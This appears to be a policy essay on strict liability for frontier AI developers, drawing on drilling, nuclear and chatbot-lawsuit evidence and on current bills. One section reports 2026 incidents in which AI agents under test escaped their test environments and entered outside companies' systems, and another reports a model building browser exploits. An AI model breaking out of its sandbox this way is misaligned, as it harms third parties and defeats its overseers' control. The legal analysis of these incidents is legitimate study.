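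The decision strengthened parents' protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. Less solvent subsidiaries accounted for most of the increase, as the judgment-proof problem predicts. The plants spent less on pollution controls. *Discussion* (Sussman, 2019), a commentary on the study, reports that their efforts to reduce pollution in the production process fell by 15% to 17%. The plants did not produce more, and Akey and Appel found no sign that parents had moved production between them.

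This is stronger evidence than the comparison of state waste laws, because the Supreme Court was settling a legal question for the whole country rather than responding to pollution in particular states. It also separates changes in care from changes in activity level, since emissions rose while output did not. The effect was modest, perhaps because the subsidiaries themselves remained strictly liable. The emissions figures come from companies' own reports to the government, and the study does not measure how many people the extra pollution harmed.

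In both the Texas and *Bestfoods* studies, the liability rule stayed the same, but who could be made to pay changed. Safety improved when small drillers needed a third party's financial backing for their obligations, and worsened when parent companies could leave subsidiaries to pay for the damage. These findings are directly relevant to any strict liability proposal, including those for AI developers, who may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

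### The Price-Anderson system for nuclear power

A serious reactor accident could cost more than almost any company owns. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of that risk, and manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse were reluctant to supply reactors that might bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance with a limit on what the industry has to pay. The government originally promised to cover part of the damage, but in 1975 Congress began to replace that promise with payments from the industry for large commercial reactors.

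The present system has two layers:

| Source of money | Current amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all large reactors, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge |
| Total with 95 reactors | About $16.3 billion |

Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident exhausts the first. Each then owes at most about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full contribution would take more than six years. If the damage exceeds the total, the industry owes no more, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims. In 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065.

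For the worst accidents, the system amounts to strict liability. Operators must give up the defense that they were not at fault, but only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". People who sue must still prove that the accident caused their injuries. The NRC has never made such a declaration. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the NRC decided that the harm outside the plant was too small to qualify, so people who sued had to rely on ordinary state law.

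The insurance covers anyone who is legally responsible for an accident, including the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. This spares suppliers the kind of legal bills that drove DuPont out of the implant market. American utilities built more than 100 reactors under the act. Supporters can reasonably say that it made private nuclear power possible, but it was not enough to keep the industry growing. Orders for new plants collapsed in the 1970s while the act was still in force.

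### Does Price-Anderson make reactors safer?

The second layer makes victims likely to be compensated, but it does little to make the owner responsible for an accident pay more than other owners. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion in damage. The insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors share the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. An owner with one reactor pays 1% of the damage it caused. It would owe the same amount for an equally damaging accident at any other plant, which gives owners a reason to watch one another.

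After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. Fear that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power and lead to tougher regulation encouraged this. Sharing the bill for accidents may have too, but no one can say how much each mattered.

Owners also have a strong reason apart from tort law to prevent accidents, because an accident can destroy the reactor. The damaged unit at Three Mile Island never ran again, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion. Insurers spent about $71 million on legal costs and claims from the public. That is about a fourteenth of the cleanup cost, which doesn't include the value of the lost reactor.

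The limit on liability further weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. How much this matters depends on the probability of such an accident, which nobody knows well. In a hypothetical accident that causes $100 billion in damage, the industry would pay $16.3 billion. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the uncovered part of the expected harm is $837,000 a year, or about 10 cents per megawatt-hour from a large reactor. Owners would hardly notice paying that. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the figure is about $10 per megawatt-hour, enough to affect which power plants a utility builds.

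A good estimate of the act's effect on safety would require a comparison with similar reactors outside the system, but all large American commercial plants have operated under Price-Anderson and close federal regulation. No accident has ever required payments from the second layer, either. A good safety record could therefore reflect the NRC's rules, the owners' fear of losing their plants, insurers' inspections or pressure from other operators, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

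Other countries provide only a rough comparison. Japan holds nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, but before the Fukushima accident of 2011 it required them to have only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security for each site. Compensation has since exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, needed government support to pay it. Unlimited liability did not prevent the accident, though one accident cannot show how careful the company would have been under another rule. It does show that unlimited liability does not ensure that a company can pay for all the harm it causes.

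## Frontier AI: current law, proposals and early evidence

No U.S. federal law makes frontier AI developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Injured people have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which courts have only begun to apply to AI. Liability became a more urgent question in 2026, when several companies disclosed that models being tested had entered other organizations' computer systems. Legislators' proposals now range from strict liability to immunity.

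### Suing an AI developer under American law

Negligence is the most dependable basis for a claim. A developer must take reasonable care toward anyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never used its models. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts usually treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. That gives each developer a reason to match its rivals' precautions, but less reason to address a risk that the whole industry neglects.

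A developer may escape liability for deliberate misuse of its model if it could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have publicly warned about many kinds of misuse, which makes it hard to argue that those kinds were unforeseeable. Some courts may still reject claims against developers, since states disagree about whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

Courts could hold AI makers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities, but this is unlikely. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts will not do so if they consider the technology socially useful. Courts also tend not to impose this form of strict liability on the manufacturer of a dangerous object once it has been sold.

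Product liability applies only if the court treats the model as a product. Courts had mostly refused to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as an early sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products.

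However, the judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Her decision does not bind other courts, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it. Even where a model counts as a product, a plaintiff suing over its design usually has to prove something close to negligence.

Laws against hacking fit AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) less well, because the main federal statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person told the agent to break in. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable". This gap exists in criminal law, and in civil law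 when the developer took reasonable care, but a careless developer could still face a negligence claim.

In 2025 California barred defendants, including developers, from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded industry groups' objection that the bill was premature and would stifle innovation. But the rule removes only that defense, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

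### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI that a company provides online. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. The EU rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempt free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The directive imposes strict product liability but makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it without excessive difficulty. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules help with the problem of precautions that courts cannot see, but strict liability without a defect requirement would address it more completely.

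Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to their property or personal data files. If an AI agent entered a business's servers, the business would have to rely on other laws. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense in some cases.

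Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same December date. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, they would have to rely on the older national rules until parliament acts.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It kept the requirement to prove fault but would have let courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside product liability therefore still depend on national law.

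### The main American proposals

The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules, but general support for liability doesn't settle how strict it should be. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Yet according to The Fulcrum, the administration's March 2026 policy framework opposed holding developers responsible for misuse by others and warned Congress against open-ended liability.

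| Proposal | Rule | Trigger | Who pays | Strict liability proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill (July 2026) | Liability without proof of fault or defect | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Frontier AI developers | Yes |
| CLAIM Act, House discussion draft (October 2026) | Liability even with reasonable care | Harm by an AI agent | Developers | Yes |
| New Jersey A5607 (October 2026) | Liability even with all reasonable care | Injury to a chatbot user | Chatbot developers and distributors | Probably |
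| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Product liability | Harm from a defective AI system | Developers, and some businesses that deploy AI | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (autumn 2026) | Close to negligence for developers | Hacking by an AI agent | Developers and operators | No |
| Lummis bill (2025) | Immunity for developers who publish technical details | Use by a licensed professional | Usually the professional | No |

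Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act has the broadest strict liability rule for developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue. Shavell's case for strict liability is strongest for third-party claims.

Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports on a bill that would protect chatbot users by giving providers a duty to ensure that using a chatbot does not injure anyone. Read literally, this would make providers liable even if the chatbot had no defect. But the bill classifies chatbots as products, and American product law has long required a defect, even though it holds sellers liable when they have taken "all possible care." A court could read a defect requirement into this bill too. An Assembly committee approved the bill 5–1, with one abstention, on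 October 19, and it then went to the Appropriations Committee.

The AI LEAD Act, proposed by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says these suits could claim defective design, failure to warn or broken warranties. A business that deploys someone else's AI could be sued if it modified or misused the system, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary says the act would cover any suit filed after it passes, even over earlier harm. Liability for past decisions can't make those decisions safer, as with the aircraft makers' old planes.

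Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, around the time of a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so this is not strict liability. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, wanted Congress to go further and recommended strict liability for deaths and serious injuries connected to AI cyber incidents.

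Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, by contrast, would give developers immunity. According to PYMNTS, they would qualify only if they published a model's main design details and a model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. Immunity would cover only use by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Publishing this information helps those professionals judge when to trust the system, but it does not guarantee that the developer has fixed the problems disclosed. Some state bills make protection depend on risk management instead, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

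Congress could also prevent states from making these choices. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal for a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models." Such a law might block the bill that the Future of Life Institute wrote for state legislatures.

### The thresholds in the model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would classify frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous, much as courts classify blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) limits the rule to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The harm must also reach at least one of these levels:

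- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill counts harm from a single event or the total over any 12-month period. Many separate deaths could therefore qualify if the victims' families could prove that one model caused them.

These limits exclude small developers and ordinary accidents, but they create a sharp jump in what a careful company would owe. If its model caused $900 million in property damage and no other qualifying harm, the company would owe nothing under the bill, but at $1.1 billion it would owe the full amount. For harm below the threshold, the company would have no new reason to take precautions that courts cannot see. The computing limit is also a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

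The bill exempts cloud providers, toolmakers and businesses that deploy the models. This protects minor suppliers from the kind of huge claims DuPont faced. A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would be in a position more like DuPont's, because it would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from other people's versions, which it could not control. Some developers would probably stop releasing weights, which would prevent some dangerous uses and many harmless ones.

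If several frontier developers contributed to a catastrophe, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, which helps when one is bankrupt and another is not. But a large catastrophe could cost more than all the responsible companies own. The Texas drilling bonds show why an insurance requirement matters in such cases, and the institute's summary of the bill doesn't include one.

### When a model under test enters another company's system

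In the best-known incident of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered outside systems during tests. Anthropic said in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that the tests had mistakenly been left connected to the internet.

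An outside company suing for negligence over an incident of this kind must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the company's loss. Suppose an independent check of the test's connections would have cost $20,000 and lowered the chance of an intrusion from 3% to 1%. If an intrusion does $5 million in damage, the check reduces expected harm by $100,000. Because that is more than the check would have cost, a developer that skipped it would fail Hand's test for negligence.

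The outside company would need the developer's records to prove this. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. A court might also infer carelessness from the event itself, as the jury did with the exploding bottle in *Escola*. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car ran a red light, a court could infer carelessness without examining its software.

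Each public incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so a developer that repeats a known mistake will have a weaker defense. It is much harder to prove that different training would have stopped the model from misbehaving once it was connected. Experts may disagree about whether such training existed, what it cost and whether it would have worked.

Now suppose the developer did carry out the check and took reasonable care in every other respect, but the model got out anyway. The developer would owe nothing under negligence but the full $5 million under strict liability. The outside company would still have to prove causation and the size of its loss.

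The remaining 1% risk also amounts to $50,000 in expected harm per test. A strictly liable developer would count that cost when deciding how many tests to run. It might drop tests of little value, but also some that would have revealed dangers before release. This matters less if the developer is also strictly liable for harm after release, because useful tests then save it money.

Even under strict liability, the outside company might not recover all its losses. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. If the company could recover only $100,000, it might not sue.

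The type of strict liability matters too. Product liability is a poor fit because the developer had not yet sold or released the model under test. The rule for abnormally dangerous activities fits better, since the developer was still in control, but a court would first have to add AI testing to the list of such activities. Among the proposals, the CLAIM Act seems the most likely to help. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply only if the losses were catastrophic or the intrusion disrupted critical infrastructure. New Jersey's bill covers injuries to users, but the outside company was not using the model.

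### What chatbot companies changed after the lawsuits

The chatbot suits provide the earliest evidence of how AI companies respond to lawsuits. When Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI announced new protections for minors, including messages directing users to a suicide prevention line. It later introduced a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. In October 2025 it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

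In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The next month it introduced parental controls and began working on a way to estimate users' ages. By August 2026 it faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or other harm.

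In Shavell's theory, liability can lead companies to take more care, as with parental controls and crisis messages, or to reduce the activity, as with closing a service to teenagers. The timing of these changes suggests that the lawsuits contributed to them, but the companies were also under pressure from regulators, legislators and the press.

| Month in 2025 | Lawsuits and other pressures | Company changes |
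|---|---|---|
| August | The Raine family sues OpenAI | OpenAI promises better safeguards |
| September | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about children's safety, and parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces its restriction on minors |

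The senators proposed their ban, the GUARD Act, the day before Character.AI announced its own restriction. A Senate committee approved the act unanimously in April 2026. Meta also announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after Reuters revealed what the company's internal rules let chatbots say to children. The Garcia and Raine families had not sued Meta, so a company could change without being sued itself.

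As with the scanner makers after the radiation accidents, nobody has separated the effect of liability from the effects of publicity and regulation. Garcia and the Raines brought both negligence and strict product liability claims, so their cases can't show which rule had more influence. The companies' announcements also don't show whether teenagers became safer, since some teenagers may have lied about their age or moved to a less careful service.

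### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers could encourage safety by charging careful companies less, but most have not priced the risk of AI at all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' AI exposure comes from "silent coverage", older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

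Silent coverage weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs a business $5,000 and lowers its expected claims by $15,000. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the business saves $5,000 by skipping the safeguard. If the policy excludes AI, the business pays the claims itself and saves $10,000 by using the safeguard. An exclusion can improve safety when the business can afford to pay claims, but it leaves victims worse off when the business cannot.

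Insurance exclusions for AI are becoming more common. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injuries and damage from generative AI. A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. One policy, sold through Lloyd's since 2025, covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. Fear of liability may not be the reason, since an error can lose a business money or customers even if nobody sues. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses think they need more of it. Most of this evidence concerns businesses that use AI, not the developers of frontier models.

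There is little information about the developers' own insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the smallest property loss that would trigger the Future of Life Institute's bill. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest combining a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers with government support, similar to the Price-Anderson system. Insurers' reluctance shows that they find the risk hard to predict, but it doesn't show that developers have become more careful or slowed their research.

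### What companies tell investors

Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have warned in annual reports that problems with their AI could lead to legal liability. Managers therefore know about the risk, but the warnings are weak evidence of its size, because companies list many possible dangers partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue.

American accounting rules also leave much of the expected cost of liability out of company accounts. A company has to record a loss from a lawsuit only when the loss is probable and the amount can be reasonably estimated. A 5% chance of owing $10 billion has an expected cost of $500 million but may never appear as an expense. Researchers therefore cannot use these accounts to measure liability exposure and compare it with spending on safety or research.

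### The missing comparison group

The new laws may not produce a clean comparison either. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, expects companies to "build to the strictest standard rather than run fifty versions". If New Jersey's bill passes and he is right, chatbots will change in every state at once, leaving researchers no unaffected users to compare with New Jersey's. The same could happen if developers redesign their models worldwide to satisfy the European directive.

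Researchers would do better to study features that companies can vary by location, such as age checks or the delay before a new model reaches each market. Even then, a change in Europe after December 2026 could be a response to either the new liability rules or the separate AI Act, parts of which the European Union began enforcing in the same year.

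## Liability in an international AI race

Opponents of strict liability for frontier AI often warn that it would let foreign rivals, especially China, take the lead. Their argument assumes that liability raises a developer's costs, that higher costs slow its work, that foreign rivals catch up because they don't bear those costs, and that losing the lead would do more harm than the liability rule prevents. The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions, and some are much weaker than others.

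European companies have made a similar argument. Galasso and Luo report that when the European Union began revising its product liability directive, businesses mainly objected that the changes would damage innovation and the region's competitiveness.

### Porter's claim about American industry

The argument is older than the debate about AI. In 1990 Michael Porter called for "a systematic overhaul of the U.S. product liability system" in a book on why some countries' industries outperform others. A year earlier, an article in *Science* quoted the head of an FDA advisory panel as saying that the United States was losing its lead in contraceptive technology. Baumann and Heine cite this in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* as an example of how liability became a question of national policy.

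Hardly any evidence tests the claim that liability makes American companies fall behind foreign ones. The few studies of liability and innovation that Galasso and Luo list compare companies, states or types of product within the United States. None measures whether American companies lost sales to foreign ones because of liability. Galasso and Luo's comparison of American and foreign implant makers comes closest, but the two groups probably differed in their access to materials, not in the liability law they faced.

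Foreign companies' success in the American market doesn't show that American liability law held domestic companies back. Japanese carmakers won many American customers in the 1980s, when American courts could hold both Japanese and domestic carmakers liable for defective cars.

### Foreign companies that sell in the same market

Liability usually depends on where a company sells its product or where the injury happens, not on where the company is based. American courts generally apply the law of the place of injury or of the state most closely connected with the case. European Union rules usually apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the company marketed the product there. A Chinese developer that sells a chatbot subscription in Ohio can therefore face the same rule as a Californian developer.

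American companies are also liable abroad. In 1994 a helicopter made by Robinson, a Californian company, crashed into the Yangtze River. A Chinese court later ordered Robinson to pay about $6.5 million, and in 2009 a federal court in California enforced the judgment.

The same rule can still cost one company more than another, because companies depend on different markets. Suppose liability costs 5% of sales in the United States. An American developer that makes 70% of its sales there loses 3.5% of its revenue, while a foreign rival that makes 10% of its sales there loses 0.5%. The rival has an advantage of 3 percentage points, but it gains nothing on the sales for which the two compete directly.

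A court must also have authority over the foreign company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court dismissed a New Jersey worker's suit against the English maker of a machine that had injured him. The company had sold through an independent American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. In a 2021 case against Ford, the Court confirmed that a company that regularly serves a state's market can be sued there over an injury in that state. An AI company with thousands of paying users in a state looks more like Ford than like the English manufacturer.

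### Where a court's power ends

Winning a judgment doesn't help much if the company keeps its money in a country that won't enforce it. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce an American judgment if they are satisfied that American courts would enforce theirs, as a court in Wuhan did in 2017. But they can refuse to enforce damages far above the actual loss, so a large punitive award would probably be worth little in China.

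A foreign company that wants to keep selling in the United States has a reason to pay American court judgments. American homeowners sued the Chinese manufacturer Taishan over drywall that gave off corrosive gases, and Taishan ignored a judgment of about $2.7 million. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Taishan and its affiliates had American business to lose, so Taishan came back, paid, and in 2019 agreed to settle other claims for $248 million.

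Freely downloadable models are a harder case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately, and The Decoder points out that the developer can no longer change it or shut it down. The developer may also have no American customers, in which case barring it from the American market would achieve little.

The possible harm is serious. In a controlled test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. If a criminal did this with a downloaded copy, the victims would have to find the criminal or sue a developer in China.

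Courts can easily reach an American business that runs a downloaded model, so it matters a great deal whether the business is liable for the harm the model causes. Suppose a closed American model costs $12, including $2 for its developer's expected liability, and a business can run an equally good Chinese model for $10. If the business is liable for harm from the Chinese model, its expected liability adds $2 and both options cost $12. If it isn't liable, the Chinese model is cheaper only because neither its developer nor the business pays for the harm.

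The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable and exempt the businesses that deploy their models. A business could then switch to a foreign model whose developer American courts can't reach, and victims of a catastrophe would lose the protection the bill is meant to provide. The AI LEAD Act partly avoids this problem. A business that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses a model is liable as a developer would be, and any other business that deploys one can be dismissed from a suit only if the developer is available and solvent.

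Military use mostly falls outside tort law in any country. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter crash sued over the design of its escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A developer building a model to the Pentagon's specifications could use the same defense. Strict liability for civilian products would therefore affect the military balance mainly by reducing the revenue and research that military AI also draws on.

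American law also has no effect on a Chinese company's sales to Chinese hospitals, factories or consumers. Whether that company has an advantage at home depends on Chinese law.

### Product liability and AI rules in China

China's Civil Code imposes strict product liability, and the country's Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger or a failure to meet official safety standards. Victims can also claim punitive damages if the manufacturer knew about the defect and someone died or suffered serious harm to their health. As in Europe, a manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

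The Civil Code also imposes strict liability for highly dangerous activities, including nuclear power and the use of explosives. It does not list AI.

Chinese courts, like American ones, have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026, a user sued an AI company over false information its chatbot gave about a university. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service, applied ordinary fault-based liability and rejected the claim. The ruling suggests that Chinese developers currently face something closer to negligence than to strict liability, though one decision doesn't settle the law for the whole country, and false information is a much milder harm than a death or a cyberattack. If the United States made its developers strictly liable, they would probably face a tougher rule at home than their Chinese rivals do.

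Regulation has the opposite effect. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow rules on training data, content and users' personal information. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before launch. Many of these rules are about political control, so they don't necessarily reduce accidents, but complying with them still takes developers time and money. The rules don't apply to research or to systems not offered to the public.

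Chinese developers therefore bear costs that their American competitors don't, so the race argument's premise that they are unburdened is false. Nobody has added up the costs for each group. If the race became close, the Chinese government could relax its rules or discourage suits against a company it considers strategically important.

### How much time would the extra cost lose?

Even a real difference in costs matters to the race only if it causes a significant delay. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size, using these assumptions:

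- A developer's effective research resources, meaning computing power, staff and the efficiency of its methods combined, triple every year.
- Liability cuts them once by a fixed share, and they then grow at the same rate as before.
- Progress depends only on these resources.
- The rival's resources don't change.

The delay is the time the developer needs to grow back to where it would have been:

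delay in years = −ln(1 − cut) ÷ ln(3)

A 10% cut gives a delay of 0.105 ÷ 1.099, or 0.096 years (about 35 days). A three-month delay requires a cut of about 24%.

The tripling is an assumption. Bogaart and colleagues provide a partial check, reporting that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table shows how the delay changes with the growth rate.

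| Yearly growth in resources | Delay from a 5% cut | Delay from a 10% cut | Delay from a 24% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 46 days | 95 days | 247 days |
| 2.5-fold | 20 days | 42 days | 109 days |
| 3-fold | 17 days | 35 days | 91 days |

The faster an industry grows, the less a given cut in research resources delays it. In the earlier example, the American developer lost 3% more of its revenue than its rival did. If its research resources fell by the same proportion, it would be delayed by about ten days.

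A lasting reduction in growth would be more serious than a single loss. If liability reduced yearly growth from 3-fold to 2.7-fold, the developer would fall another 35 days behind its original path each year, or 105 days after three years. This could happen if investors became less willing to finance each new generation of models.

Liability need not reduce research. Viscusi and Moore found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research among American manufacturers, though partly because companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. An AI developer that moves researchers from making models more capable to making them safer may progress more slowly in the race, even though its total spending stays the same.

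### The gap between open and closed models

The delay can be compared with how far the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading closed models, which are all American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

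The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in its own cyber tests that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months.

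| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap | One-off cut that would cause an equal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 93 days | 24% |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months | 31% |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 42% to 47% |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | 31% to 47% |

Under the tripling assumption, a 10% cut would erase more than a third of the smallest gap. To close that gap entirely, liability would have to take about a quarter of a leading developer's research resources and none of its rival's.

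These gaps are not the same as a national lead, however. Raschka notes that companies in either country may have better models that they haven't released. Chinese companies can also sell a model before they publish its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and Moonshot released the weights on November 4. Raschka's gap was 64 days to the release of the weights, but only 52 days to the start of sales.

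The measured gap also depends on release dates. It grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after the weights came out because no better open-weight model was released. One strong release could halve it in a day, even if neither country's research had changed.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If progress depended only on resources that triple each year, this sevenfold advantage would give the United States a lead of about 1.8 years, far more than any of the measured gaps. The comparison is rough, because American companies use much of this computing power to serve customers and Chinese companies can rent some of it. But it suggests that extra resources produce a smaller lead than the calculation implies, in which case a 10% cut in resources would cause a delay of less than 35 days.

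Part of the explanation may be that followers learn from the leader, by copying its published methods or training on its models' answers. If the leader slows down, followers that rely on this will slow down too, but a rival that makes its own discoveries won't, and could overtake the leader.

### Delayed releases

Liability may delay developers less by reducing their research budgets than by making them hold finished models back for more testing. If every leading American model came out 60 days later, Raschka's gap would fall from 93 days to 33, even with no cut in research spending. To cause the same delay through money alone, liability would have to cut research resources by about 16%.

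The medical device companies that Galasso and Luo studied responded to mass lawsuits by delaying new products, while their patenting held steady. If AI developers respond similarly, their public releases will slow more than the research in their labs.

How much a delayed release matters depends on what the race is about. A company that releases a model late loses sales and the chance to learn from users, and its customers may move to a foreign model and stay there. But the company can still use the finished model to help build the next one, and its government may be able to use the model too. The delay also makes the model harder for rivals to copy. If the fear is that another country will develop a dangerous capability first, delaying releases does much less damage than delaying research.

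Strict liability is also meant to cause some delay. Finding a serious flaw in sixty days of testing is worth more than sixty days of sales, and a developer that would have to pay for the harm from that flaw has a reason to weigh the testing against the lost sales.

### What models of competition predict

Economists have modeled parts of this problem. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a company developing a driverless car. The company decides how much to invest in safety each year, when to launch and what price to charge. Under the model's version of strict liability, the company pays a fixed share of the harm from accidents.

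Raising a company's share of liability makes its car safer in the long run, but the company launches later and sells fewer cars, which gives it less reason to invest in the early years. In a simulation of the American car market, the company with no liability has the safest car for about the first eight years. A company with a 29% share, the highest at which it will still develop the car, takes 20 years to become the safest.

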